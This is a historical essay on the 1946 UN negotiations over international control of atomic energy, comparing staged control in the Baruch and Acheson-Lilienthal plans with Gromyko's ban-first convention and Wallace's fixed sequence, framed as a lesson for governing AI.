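# Staged or all at once: how to bring a dangerous technology under international control, from the 1946 atomic debate to AI

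## The 1946 question and three ways to answer it

In 1946 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries negotiated over the international control of atomic energy in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), created that January. International control meant binding rules on the technology that would apply to every state and that an international body would check or run. Both great powers said they wanted to eliminate atomic weapons. They disagreed about the order of steps, above all whether the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, should give them up before or after a system of control was working. The talks failed and an arms race followed. People who want governments to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have since looked to the episode for guidance. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), for instance, studies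 it as a rare moment when influential people in a state seriously considered giving up their country's technological monopoly.

### Why the order of steps mattered

American officials knew that their monopoly was temporary. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime science, estimated in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, as Gosling recounts in *The Manhattan Project* (1999). *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the study by State Department consultants behind the American proposal, was vaguer, predicting that the position would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

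Control was also harder because the uranium and much of the equipment used for power stations could be used for bombs. The UN Atomic Energy Commission found in its *Report to the Security Council* (1946) that the production processes for the two uses were "identical and inseparable" until a very late point in manufacture. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that a country that could build a reactor for electricity could also build one to make plutonium for weapons.

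So a bare promise not to make bombs would have been very hard to check. The UNAEC thought secret bomb-making was almost impossible to detect directly, which meant that verification (checking that the other parties comply) had to start much earlier, when the ore left the ground. Inspectors could watch mines and refineries, but at the plants that enriched uranium or extracted plutonium, accounting for material was too unreliable to show whether any had gone missing, so the UNAEC wanted an international agency to run those plants. Surveying the world's uranium, recruiting and training a staff, and taking over factories would take years.

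Those years are the transition period, the time between signing an agreement and putting it fully into operation. If states could have installed complete verification overnight, the order of steps would hardly have mattered. But during a long transition, whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would be vulnerable if the other side then stopped.

The transition exposed both the United States and its rivals to risk. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants considered American secrets separately from American bombs, stockpiles and plants. The United States could not take back a secret once it had shared it, but the consultants doubted that early disclosure of theory would help a rival very much. It might save no significant time, or a year or so, and the rival would still need an industrial programme lasting many years. The bombs, stockpiles and plants would stay on American soil throughout the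 transition. If the plan broke down, the consultants wrote, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons."

That sentence was meant to reassure Americans, but it could alarm a Soviet official. The new international authority's first big job would be to find and control raw materials, including those on Soviet territory, so the Soviet Union would have to open its mines to foreigners while American bombs still existed. If Washington then lost interest, Moscow would have revealed its raw materials and received nothing in return.

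The danger also changed as a plan advanced. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, gave the UNAEC rough estimates in *The Baruch Plan* (1946). A country starting from nothing might need several years to produce a bomb. Once the authority had built plants for peaceful purposes around the world, a government that seized one might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Safer plant design might lengthen the warning. Still, success in the early steps would have shortened the time a cheat needed later, so a party that felt safe at an early stage had reason to reassess the risk at later ones.

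### From Hiroshima to the Soviet test

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the bombings led the Soviet Union to speed up its own project and Britain to restart the one it had paused. In November the American, British and Canadian leaders met in Washington and proposed a UN commission on atomic energy. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers took up the idea in Moscow in late December.

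The Soviet negotiators there were surprisingly willing to agree, but they insisted on one change, which was that the commission answer to the Security Council in matters affecting security, as the Department of Energy recounts in *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, while a majority of states in the General Assembly leaned towards the United States.

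United Nations records show that Britain then submitted the resolution on behalf of six powers, including the Soviet Union. The General Assembly adopted it unanimously on 24 January 1946. Andrei Vyshinsky, the head of the Soviet delegation, called it the first important act in the UN's efforts for peace, according to *U.N.O. and Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946) gave the new commission four subjects: the exchange of scientific information, the control of atomic energy, the elimination of atomic and other weapons of mass destruction, and safeguards against cheating. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council plus Canada. The commission made decisions by majority vote, with no veto, and could only make recommendations.

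On 14 June 1946 Baruch presented the American plan, under which an Atomic Development Authority would take charge of dangerous atomic activities everywhere and the United States would give up its bombs once control was working. On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a convention to ban the bomb first. The delegates spent most of the rest of the year on the difference between these two proposals. In July H. V. Evatt of Australia, who chaired the first round of informal talks, listed three differences they would have to resolve. The first was whether to negotiate a treaty that only outlawed atomic weapons or to put the ban inside a general plan of control.

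The delegates made no further progress on that and turned to their scientists. In September the scientific committee reported unanimously that it knew of no technical reason to think effective control impossible, but it did not address the politics. The Soviet member voted in favour but added that the committee had worked from limited information, so most of its conclusions were hypothetical.

On 30 December the UNAEC adopted its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report closely followed American proposals. Later accounts often get the details of the vote wrong. Some place it in the Security Council, and both Gosling's book and the Department of Energy, which drew on it, date the vote to 31 December.

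Sources from the time settle the matter. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home at 6.25 that evening that the Commission had approved the report "to-day". Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, put the vote at 3.27 p.m. and named the ten states in favour: the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative*, congratulated Baruch on winning acceptance "by the Commission". The report and the letter that carried it to the Security Council are dated 31 December. Delegates there were still discussing the report in mid-February, as the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows.

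The two bodies are easy to confuse because they had nearly the same member states, but the UNAEC's ten-to-nothing vote was a recommendation and bound nobody. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any binding decision by the Security Council.

Debate continued listlessly into 1948. That year the United States proposed suspending the UNAEC's work, and most of the Commission agreed. The Ukrainian Soviet delegate, Manuilsky, told the UN Security Council in June that the proposal was designed to wreck the Assembly's resolutions on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant had expected a Soviet bomb slightly sooner, and the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants slightly later.

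### Three answers

Suppose rival states want to bring a dangerous technology under control, but none trusts the others to follow if it goes first. Broadly, they have three options.

Under *staged control*, states agree on one plan and carry it out in steps. They must complete each step, or judge it sufficient, before the next one starts. Baruch's plan was staged. States gain experience of one another before they give up what they value most, and the state that gives up its advantage last is the safest during the process.

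A *single settlement* is an agreement that fixes all of the parties' main obligations at the start. At least on paper, neither side has to wonder whether the other will do its part five years later. But the parties have to face all the hard questions before they have any experience of working together.

*Separate limited agreements* are treaties that each settle one part of the problem without committing states to settle the rest. An example would be a treaty that banned atomic tests but left existing stockpiles alone. States can sign such a treaty without first agreeing on what should follow, and they may never go further.

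Staged control and separate limited agreements both proceed gradually, but they differ in what a state owes after the first step. Under a staged plan, the state has already promised to take the remaining steps if certain conditions are met. A state that signs a limited treaty has promised only what is in that treaty, and can decline to negotiate another without breaking a commitment.

### Agreeing at once and acting at once

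Much of the argument over stages, in 1946 and since, has confused whether the parties *agree* on everything at once with whether they *carry out* everything at once. A couple who sign a mortgage settle all its terms in an afternoon and then pay for twenty-five years. Governments can do the same with a treaty. In its fifth recommendation, the majority of the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) called for one treaty covering the entire programme, with a schedule for putting it into effect step by step.

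The confusion goes back to the founding resolution. The General Assembly had said that "the work of the Commission should proceed by separate stages", each of which would build confidence before the next. Read plainly, that refers to the Commission's own work, which was to inquire and recommend. It describes staged agreement, which means settling one part and seeing how it goes before taking up another. But in June Baruch cited the same resolution in support of staged execution, in which control would come into effect in successive stages under a single charter. The wording is loose enough to allow both readings.

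The usual picture of cautious Americans and all-or-nothing Russians fits how each side wanted to carry out an agreement, but not how each wanted to reach one. On agreement, the Americans wanted everything at once. The UNAEC's majority adopted their recommendations as "interdependent and not severable", with the ban on bombs as one clause among many. Gromyko wanted a decision on the ban first, and according to the Australian Delegation, United Nations, he was still asking for it on the day of the vote. On execution, the American bombs would go late in a long schedule, while the Soviet convention would forbid them from the start.

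The Soviet position is still closest to the single settlement, because the obligation both sides cared about most, doing without the bomb, did not depend on anyone's later judgement. It is an imperfect example, though, because in June Gromyko wanted to put off the measures for ensuring that states kept the ban until the ban was in force.

People were still mixing up the two questions fifteen years later. In a 1961 speech to the UN, reproduced by the Miller Center, President Kennedy contrasted people who wanted a gradual approach with people who talked only of "the final and total achievement", and offered a programme of disarmament in balanced stages to satisfy both. He could do that because the two positions were not necessarily contradictory. A person can insist both on total disarmament as the agreed goal and on gradual steps to reach it.

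### Who decides that the next stage begins

A staged plan needs a way to start each stage. In a *fixed sequence*, the parties write the order, dates or triggers into the treaty. *Discretionary stages* begin only when one party, usually the stronger, judges that conditions are right. Even if the steps are the same, the weaker party's position is very different under the two arrangements.

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants considered several ways to time the steps but did not choose among them. A charter might forbid a step until a set number of years had passed, or until some event had occurred, such as the control of raw materials reaching a certain level of effectiveness. Or it might require the new authority to certify that it had raw materials under satisfactory control before it moved on to its other functions. A date is the hardest of these to dispute, but it arrives whether or not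 anyone is ready. Someone has to declare that an event has happened, and certification by an international body involves a fair amount of judgement.

The covering letter to their report contains an example of discretion in the full sense. According to the copy at the Nuclear Museum, the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs either when it proposed the plan or when the plan began to operate. How long production continued would be one of the "basic decisions of high policy", and the letter gives the other parties no say in it.

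In his speech three months later, Baruch left the choice open, saying the charter should either fix the stages or set out some other way of moving from one to the next. In December the UNAEC's majority settled on a mixture in which the treaty would set the sequence and the UNAEC would decide when one stage was complete and the next could start.

Moscow may have seen little difference between this compromise and letting the Americans decide when a stage began. The compromise seemed fair because it gave that decision to an international body, the UNAEC, instead of Washington. But the UNAEC decided by majority, and it had just voted ten to nothing, with the Soviet Union abstaining.

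Nobody finished the plan, so it is impossible to say how much discretion it would have contained. In 1950, when the Soviet Union was already making atomic weapons, a State Department document still listed the detailed stages of transition as work that had "yet to be done".

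## The case for stages: the American plans of 1945 and 1946

The first American ideas about control had no stages. In a memorandum for President Roosevelt in July 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not say what should come first. Bush and Conant proposed sharing science and sending international inspectors that September, again in no particular order. Zaidi and Dafoe identify a memorandum Bush wrote in November 1945 as the first staged plan. Three more American plans followed within about seven months, and all of them left the bombs to a late stage.

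### Bush's three stages

James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, was reluctant to negotiate at all. According to the Department of Energy, he told two colleagues in October 1945 that he would urge Truman to procrastinate. But Truman was due to meet the British and Canadian prime ministers in mid-November, so on 3 November Byrnes asked Bush for a policy paper, which Bush dated 5 November.

In his first stage, the United Nations would set up an agency to spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to basic research in every country. In the second, the UN would build an inspection system while states gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants, leaving the most practical and most secret know-how until last. States would promise to use what they learned only for commercial purposes. In the third, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

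The first stage would have burdened all countries about equally, since all would open their laboratories. In the second, other states would let inspectors in and the United States would give away its technical lead. Only the third stage would have burdened the United States alone. So Bush was willing to share secrets while the bombs still existed, which makes sense given that he expected the American lead to be short and the secrets would lose their value anyway.

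His order of steps left a gap of some years in which the bombs would just sit there. In a short supplement, Bush and Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, asked "what do we do with our bombs in the meantime". *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* gives their tentative answer. The United States would go on making the explosive material, but at a suitable point in the talks it would announce that it did not intend to assemble this material into bombs. It would store the metal in bars, keep it for future power stations, and invite international inspectors to see it once a workable inspection system existed. A country that kept its material this way could not use it in a surprise attack. They thought the only disadvantage to the United States would be some delay if it ever needed the bombs.

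Of all the plans, this one probably came closest to an early American concession on the weapons themselves. But Bush and Groves did not mention the bombs that the United States had already assembled, and until inspectors arrived, other countries would have had to take Washington's word about the rest. American officials would soon refuse to accept that kind of promise from anyone else.

### A looser draft and a stricter clause

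Byrnes adopted a modified version of Bush's plan in December. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute his change of mind to his discovery that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. Two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, headed the committee that drafted the version he took to Moscow. They built on Bush's plan but made the important change of allowing a stage to begin before the previous one was complete.

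If each stage must be finished before the next begins, one government can hold up the whole plan by delaying a single stage. Suppose inspectors can enter every laboratory, but the survey of the world's uranium has stalled in one country. Every later stage would have to wait. Cohen and Pasvolsky's rule would have prevented that, but it would also have weakened the protection that stages were meant to give, because the United States could have started sharing its know-how while the inspection system was half built.

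The conference replaced the looser rule with a stricter one. After making his original proposal, Byrnes asked the other ministers to add a clause requiring the new commission to work by stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began. (The Department of State's record prints "staffs", apparently a slip for "stages".) He took the clause from the declaration that Truman and the two prime ministers had issued on 15 November. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, replied that this was a new suggestion and that he would have to consider it. Leneice Wu, who wrote a history of the Baruch plan for Congress in 1972, says the Soviets agreed mainly in exchange for the commission's close link to the Security Council.

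Wu also suggests that the Americans wanted it because they feared that merely joining the commission might oblige them to release information about weapons, either to make the talks possible or to set up the control system. At this point, then, stages served to protect American secrets during the negotiations.

The wording confused people at once. TIME's *International Safety in a Package* mistook the commission's four subjects for its four stages. In that order, states would eliminate atomic weapons at step three and bring in effective inspection at step four, the opposite of what Bush intended. Senators were angry with Byrnes when he came home, however they read the list.

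### How a timetable got into the Acheson-Lilienthal report

The fullest plan came in March 1946 in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Five people worked on it for about seven weeks: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory; David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency; and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They answered to a committee that included Bush, Conant and Groves and was led by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State.

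The consultants did not want to write a timetable. According to Wu, the only step their first draft put in sequence was a survey of raw materials, which had to come first because the new Authority could do little else until it knew where the uranium was. Bush, Conant and Groves pressed for a fuller sequence. Bush pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept its large armies. If international control took effect in a single step and the United States gave up its bombs, the Soviet Union would immediately be the stronger side. Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

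The consultants were realistic about the Soviet Union and agreed that the shift to international control would have to be orderly. But they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into a plan that needed those countries' agreement, and they worried that a schedule drawn up in Washington would alienate them. Since somebody else would write the section if they refused, they unhappily wrote it themselves and kept it general.

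The consultants' solution was to sort the steps into two kinds. Some had to come in a certain order for the plan to work. The Authority could not run a reactor before it had fuel, or negotiate about plants with people who did not know what the plants did. The order of the other steps affected only whether governments would sign. The consultants put the transfer of the American plants, stockpiles and bombs in this second group and left it to the negotiators.

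That position was more candid than the later American one. The consultants in effect admitted that no technical fact required the United States to disarm last. They thought the sequence might decide whether other countries accepted control at all, but they treated it as a matter for bargaining. American caution, in their view, should depend partly on how earnest the other side was.

### What the Authority would run

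Under the consultants' plan, the Atomic Development Authority would own and operate everything they classed as dangerous: the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the plants that separate uranium for bombs and the large reactors that make plutonium. It would also do research, eventually including work on explosives. States and companies could keep safer work, such as running small research reactors and power plants that used "denatured" fuel, treated so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it, but they would need a licence.

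Barnard and colleagues preferred international ownership to a police force of inspectors because it would make violations easier to prove. When nations own uranium plants, an inspector has to work out what the owners intend. But if no state may mine uranium, any national uranium mine is a violation, whatever its purpose. A government might manage to hide one site, but they doubted that anyone could hide the whole chain from mine to bomb on a scale big enough to matter.

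They therefore expected little large-scale inspection except of raw materials. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body like the International Court, which could ask the government to let inspectors in. They admitted that this idea raised many questions.

The consultants wrote that the faster the Authority got control of ores, the better the chance of avoiding the more burdensome kinds of inspection later. Raw materials therefore came first for a technical reason, though this order also suited Washington.

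Denaturing was the weak point. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it is not technically possible, although people then believed it was. Baruch already had doubts. Without denaturing, some of the "safe" plants under national control would have been closer to producing a bomb than the consultants supposed, and the Authority would have had less warning of a breach.

### Disclosure and transfer, step by step

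Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes with a covering letter that described at least four points at which the United States would have to release information. During the UN talks, other governments would need enough to understand whether the proposals could work. Once states had founded the Authority, it would need most of the remaining science. When it was ready to produce material, it would need industrial know-how. It would not need to know how to build a bomb until the last stage, when it took on research into explosives.

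The committee estimated that the first release of information might save as much as a year for a country that had the industry, scientists and ores to make atomic weapons within five years. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast, and it expected no appreciable saving in a slower programme. Its members were too confident. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years after they signed the letter, though no part of the plan had come into force.

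They had a better reason for thinking that the first step would give away little. In December 1945 seven scientists, including the wartime heads of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, had sorted the project's secrets into those to publish at once, those to publish eventually, and those to keep secret unless effective international control existed. Barnard and colleagues checked what the UN negotiators would need against this list. Much of it was already public. Some of the rest was in the class for immediate release, and the remainder was perhaps a third of the class for eventual release. The negotiators would need nothing from the third class. The seven scientists had assumed that there would be no international control, and had recommended publishing because secrecy would hurt American science. The first step would therefore mostly release material that American scientists wanted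 to publish anyway, although some of it would come out sooner.

Physical things would move in a similar order, from raw materials to industrial production to explosives. Put side by side, the two sequences look like this:

| Point in the plan | What the United States would disclose | What the Authority would take on | What other states would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN talks, before any treaty | Theory needed to judge the proposals | Nothing; it would not exist yet | Nothing yet |
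| Authority founded | Most remaining science, and everything bearing on ores | A world survey, then control of uranium and thorium | Secrecy about their ores and national control of them |
| Authority ready to produce | Industrial know-how | Existing American plants and new plants in other countries | Dangerous plants and reactors of their own |
| Last stage | How to build the bomb | Explosives and research on them | Weapons work of their own |

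The timing was firm only for the upper half of this. The consultants listed the American assets that would need careful scheduling: the ore supplies, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made bomb material, the stocks of that material, the bombs and Los Alamos. Some would close, some would pass to the Authority, and some would gain counterparts abroad, but the consultants gave no dates for these changes.

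One of the Authority's first tasks might have been to set up a system for recording and accounting for activity in the American production plants, which would have given foreigners some view of bomb production while it continued. Once the parties had agreed on a schedule, the United States would also have had to release information fast enough for the Authority to do its work at each stage. The consultants warned that if Washington was too cautious, the Authority might never get started. A Soviet critic could fairly answer that the duty to share knowledge applied to every state, and that there was no timetable for the stock of bombs, which was his real concern.

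The committee left open an early end to bomb-making. Its members wrote that their letter should not be taken to mean that the United States should, or should not, stop at the outset or at any particular time. Bush and Groves both signed the letter, but it omitted their offer of the previous November to leave new material unassembled.

### A balance of plants

If the Authority owned the world's dangerous plants, someone might seize them. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend itself. Any United Nations guard at a plant would be little more than a token against the host country's army.

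They proposed to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations. The treaty would probably set the locations, so as to keep what they called a "strategic balance". If one government seized the facilities on its territory, others would have similar facilities on theirs and need not fall behind. The same arrangement would preserve the balance if the Authority, or even the United Nations, collapsed. To make seizure less tempting, the Authority would also hold as little bomb-grade material as it sensibly could and choose plant designs that were hard to convert to making weapons.

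The consultants planned for the possibility that trust would break down or the Authority would collapse, and tried to ensure that no country would then be much ahead of its rivals. One of them imagined the ruler of a fictional Ruritania throwing out the Authority's staff and seizing a plant. The ruler would then need about a year to build a bomb. The other members would notice that their inspectors were missing, get no satisfactory answer, and go to war with conventional weapons, bombing the plant first. Baruch was less comfortable with this, and thought the warning might be as short as three months.

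Barnard and colleagues wrote openly that other countries needed the balance because, with all the important plants in the United States, they could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret atomic programmes of their own. A country that feared the United States would feel safer only as the Authority built similar plants within its borders.

But the Soviet Union would have had to wait years for that protection, until the new plants were running, while the United States had it from the first day of the transition. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, later made this imbalance central to his criticism of American policy.

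### What Baruch kept and what he changed

Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the American case at the UN. Baruch did not want merely to deliver someone else's report, and Zaidi and Dafoe give this as one possible reason he changed it. Other possible reasons are that he wanted to reduce the risk to the United States if the Soviets broke their word, and to leave room for private business.

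In his speech of 14 June, Baruch kept the Authority, the priority for raw materials and the consultants' approach to disclosure. The United States would reveal what the talks required, and would reveal more only after states had ratified a treaty. He also kept the stages, saying that the United States was ready to yield control of its atomic activities to the Authority "to the extent required by each stage".

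Baruch's changes made the Authority less of an owner and more of a regulator. The consultants would have had it run every uranium mine. Baruch spoke instead of its "dominion" over raw materials, a word he chose so that private and national firms could keep mining under licence. The Authority would still own the uranium and thorium they produced. It would license and inspect activities that he did not consider dangerous to world security, and its representatives would have to be free to come and go. This made the Authority more acceptable to American mining companies, but it would have meant more foreign inspectors in every country's industry, which Soviet delegates attacked in the months that followed.

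Baruch also added swift and certain penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues had all opposed this when he raised it. They saw the plan as a way to warn other countries in time to protect themselves, and did not believe anyone could offer absolute security. Baruch thought a warning was not enough, and his insistence led to the long dispute about the veto.

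He added almost nothing about the order of steps. Wu finds no more detail on stages in the speech, or in the American memoranda that followed it, than the consultants had supplied in March. In the first memorandum, the delegation proposed that the treaty specify when, and under what conditions, national possession of atomic weapons would become illegal. The Americans did not suggest a time for disposing of their existing bombs in either the first memorandum or the second.

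The commission's majority later proposed that states should eliminate atomic weapons when the control system had reached a stage that would "clearly signify to the world" that its safeguards protected everyone taking part. To a Soviet delegate, this test meant that the bombs would be eliminated when enough other people felt safe. A treaty could have made the test definite, for instance by naming the mines and plants that the Authority had to control first.

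Zaidi and Dafoe call the result a hidden American veto, because Washington could abandon the process partway through and lose little. The description is apt, but Baruch inherited this feature from the consultants, who had given priority to raw materials and left the bombs until late. He added a demand that the Soviets give up their veto over punishment, which made the American position look more lopsided than it had in March.

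### Why supporters thought the order was right

The plan's American supporters saw the stages as an honest answer to the problem of checking. If all states promised in 1946 to have no atomic weapons, it would be easy to confirm whether the United States had kept its promise, since everyone knew that it had bombs and roughly where it made them. Nobody could confirm whether other states had kept theirs until the Authority had taken over the mines and plants, so the United States would be carrying out its side years before it could know whether anybody else had.

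Destroying the bombs would not remove the danger either. In the second year of the talks, the Soviet delegation proposed an amendment calling for the destruction of finished and unfinished atomic weapons. The American delegate replied that the main issue was the material inside them. Both sides agreed that this material should not be destroyed because it was too valuable as fuel for power stations. But a government that broke up its bombs and kept the material could make new ones. Unless the Authority took charge of the material, the world would have fewer weapons for a time but little more security. The American argument on this point seems very strong, though it shows only that elimination needed a working Authority to receive the material, not that every other part of the system had to be finished first.

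Another argument for stages was deterrence. Bush had argued that, after demobilisation, the bomb offset the Soviet army. Truman told Baruch more bluntly in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. By disarming last, the United States would still have its weapons if the Soviets cheated, rather than having to rebuild an arsenal in the middle of a crisis with fewer troops than its opponent. Acheson added that a quarrel with the Soviet Union over something unrelated to atomic energy could wreck the plan half way through, and he did not want the United States to have given up its lead by then.

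Acheson also saw the transition as a test of whether Stalin would honour an agreement. Nobody in Washington knew, and a first stage might settle the question when more argument about his intentions probably would not. Once everyone was "playing pool", in the phrase attributed to Acheson, the organisation could move on to the next phase. If the first phase revealed bad faith, the organisation would stop there. A mistake would do little harm at the start, when the United States had disclosed only some theory. Game theorists later formally modelled this kind of reasoning.

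How much such a test reveals depends on what the other side must do to pass it. Admitting geologists to uranium deposits was a serious demand to make of Stalin's government, and a refusal would have been informative. But a government that would gladly have given up atomic weapons might also have refused, for fear of showing its ores to a rival that still had bombs. Acheson's test could not easily distinguish that government from one that meant to cheat.

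Barnard and his fellow consultants also had an argument for Americans who wanted no agreement at all. International control might end the monopoly somewhat sooner, but it would give the country warning of an attack, whereas without it rivals would work in secret. Staged control looked like a sacrifice when compared with an open-ended monopoly, but the consultants expected an arms race instead. In that case the United States would sacrifice little, because giving up its bombs at the end of the process would mean losing only an advantage it was bound to lose anyway.

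Supporters of stages could therefore present the plan as generous, as Baruch did in an October 1946 speech at Freedom House in New York. He said the United States would destroy its bombs if the world joined a pact that made everyone secure from atomic war, and he asked why America alone should disarm as a gesture of good will. He argued that if the parties had to make equal sacrifices, each should take part. He was describing the finished system, in which every country would have given up the same things.

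## The case for one settlement: Gromyko, Wallace and the later Soviet offers

The United Nations' three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) covered only atomic weapons. Gromyko presented it on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. States that joined would promise never to use the weapons and would ban making or storing them. They would destroy all they had, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention coming into force. Any breach would be a most serious international crime against humanity, and each government would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties.

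Those terms come from Gromyko's account two years later, in a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). The Australian delegation to the United Nations reported in 1946 that the three months ran from signature, which would have given the United States even less time.

The convention set a deadline for the ban but created no inspectors. Gromyko proposed separately that the UNAEC set up a committee to prevent harmful uses of atomic energy. The committee would work out a system of sanctions, among other things, but there was no deadline for enforcement to begin.

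At first Gromyko seemed to leave punishment to national courts. According to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from July 1946, he said that nations would punish violators within their own borders, as the principle of sovereignty required. That might work against a company or a laboratory, but everyone was worried about violations by governments. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that on 31 July he told a private meeting that other delegates had misunderstood him. The Security Council would act against an offending state and impose sanctions if necessary. But the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto sanctions, so neither had much reason to fear them. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control.

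### Why the ban should come first

Gromyko's favourite argument was that control existed to make sure states kept a promise, so they had to make the promise first. That seems right, but it does not settle when anyone should act. A bank decides to protect its customers' money before it builds a vault, but it waits for the vault before moving the money in. The American delegate John Hickerson gave another reply in later talks, recorded in the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949). He said that even if no atomic weapons existed, governments would want a system of control in case somebody invented them.

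A better argument was that no bargain over control could be fair while one party kept making the weapon. In July 1946 Gromyko asked why nations should build up stockpiles of atomic weapons if they all agreed that atomic energy should serve only the benefit of mankind. If the talks and the first stages of control took five years, the United States would end them with more bombs than it had at the start, while the Soviet Union would have opened its mines to foreigners. Each time Soviet leaders had to decide whether to go on, they would face a larger American arsenal. The United States could hold out for better terms, because waiting made it stronger.

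This is the strongest case for the Soviet order, and the Americans had no good answer to it, since they had refused to say when production would stop. But it supports only a halt to production. Gromyko's draft also required the United States to destroy its existing bombs within three months, a much larger demand.

Even so, the draft was less drastic for the United States than it sounds. It banned weapons but did not close the plants that made their explosive material. After destroying its bombs, the United States would still have had Oak Ridge, Hanford and people who knew how to build more, so it would have been closer to rearming than any other country. Gromyko also argued that the American advantage could not last. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of his June speech from the National Library of New Zealand, he said the secret of producing atomic energy would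 inevitably become the property of many countries.

The other delegates doubted that states would keep a promise. Eelco van Kleffens of the Netherlands cited earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoning wells and firing explosive projectiles. In its December report, the majority held that a ban was an essential part of control but could not by itself ensure that states used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, or protect those that kept the agreement from those that evaded it. Gromyko sent Moscow a copy of the report's proposed conclusions, which the Wilson Center (1946) has published in translation.

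Gromyko answered in 1948 that one could say the same of any treaty, and states signed treaties all the time. His answer overlooks how much damage a violation can do before other countries can respond. If a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners usually find out and can retaliate before the damage is severe. But a country that secretly built atomic bombs after its rival had destroyed its own might reveal them only when it wanted to use them or threaten somebody.

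### Wallace's definite sequence

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former vice-president, thought the American plan was unfair but did not want Gromyko's treaty. In a long letter to Truman on 23 July 1946, excerpted as *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), he asked how American conduct since the war must look to other nations. The United States was still producing bombs and was testing them at Bikini, in the Pacific. It was also seeking air bases across half the globe from which it could bomb the other half. Wallace feared that this made America's commitment to peace look insincere, and he asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not.

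Wallace proposed a treaty with "a definite sequence of events" for establishing international control. He accepted that the United States would disarm over time, but he objected to letting it decide when. The treaty would determine when American obligations fell due, and the United States could not postpone them because it still felt unsafe. All the main promises, including the American one, would be made in a single settlement and bind from the start, but states would carry them out in a fixed sequence. This put Wallace somewhere between Baruch and Gromyko.

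Wallace used a card game to explain why he thought the American plan was unfair. The Soviet Union's two cards were American ignorance of how far its scientists had got and of how much uranium it had. The United States held much stronger cards in its bombs, working plants, bombers and bases. Yet the plan asked the Soviet Union to show both of its cards first, after which the United States would decide whether to go on playing.

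The comparison works because the Soviet cards were secrets, which would lose their value once shown. The United States lost nothing when other countries learned that it had bombs, and might even gain, because a known weapon frightens people. If the agreement collapsed after the first stage, the Americans would know how soon to expect a Soviet bomb and where the ore for it came from, while the Russians would have learned nothing new about American bombs.

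Wallace did leave out the science that the United States would have disclosed during the negotiations, though this would have been a weak opening concession. His comparison also does little to address the risk that Baruch cared about most. The Soviet Union could show both of its cards and still be hiding something, such as a mine, and a treaty that fixed the date for American disarmament would oblige the United States to disarm without knowing. A definite sequence could meet this worry only if each step were triggered by an event that inspectors could confirm, such as their taking control of particular mines.

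Wallace worried less about that risk because he expected the American lead to lose its value. He thought several countries would have atomic bombs within five or ten years, and that once two of them could destroy each other's cities, it would hardly matter which had more. Officials who relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army saw the next few years very differently. Wallace did not promise success. Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, a newspaper summary of the letter, reports that he wanted to seek agreement even though the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had caught up. He also told Truman that Soviet negotiators insisted on "a visible quid pro quo" in every agreement. A treaty that matched each Soviet concession with an American one would presumably have suited them better than a promise of later generosity.

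The Commerce Department published the letter in September, when it looked likely to leak, and Truman asked Wallace to resign the same month. Baruch was furious. *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* quotes the charge that Wallace's account of the American plan was "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had caused the impasse at the UN.

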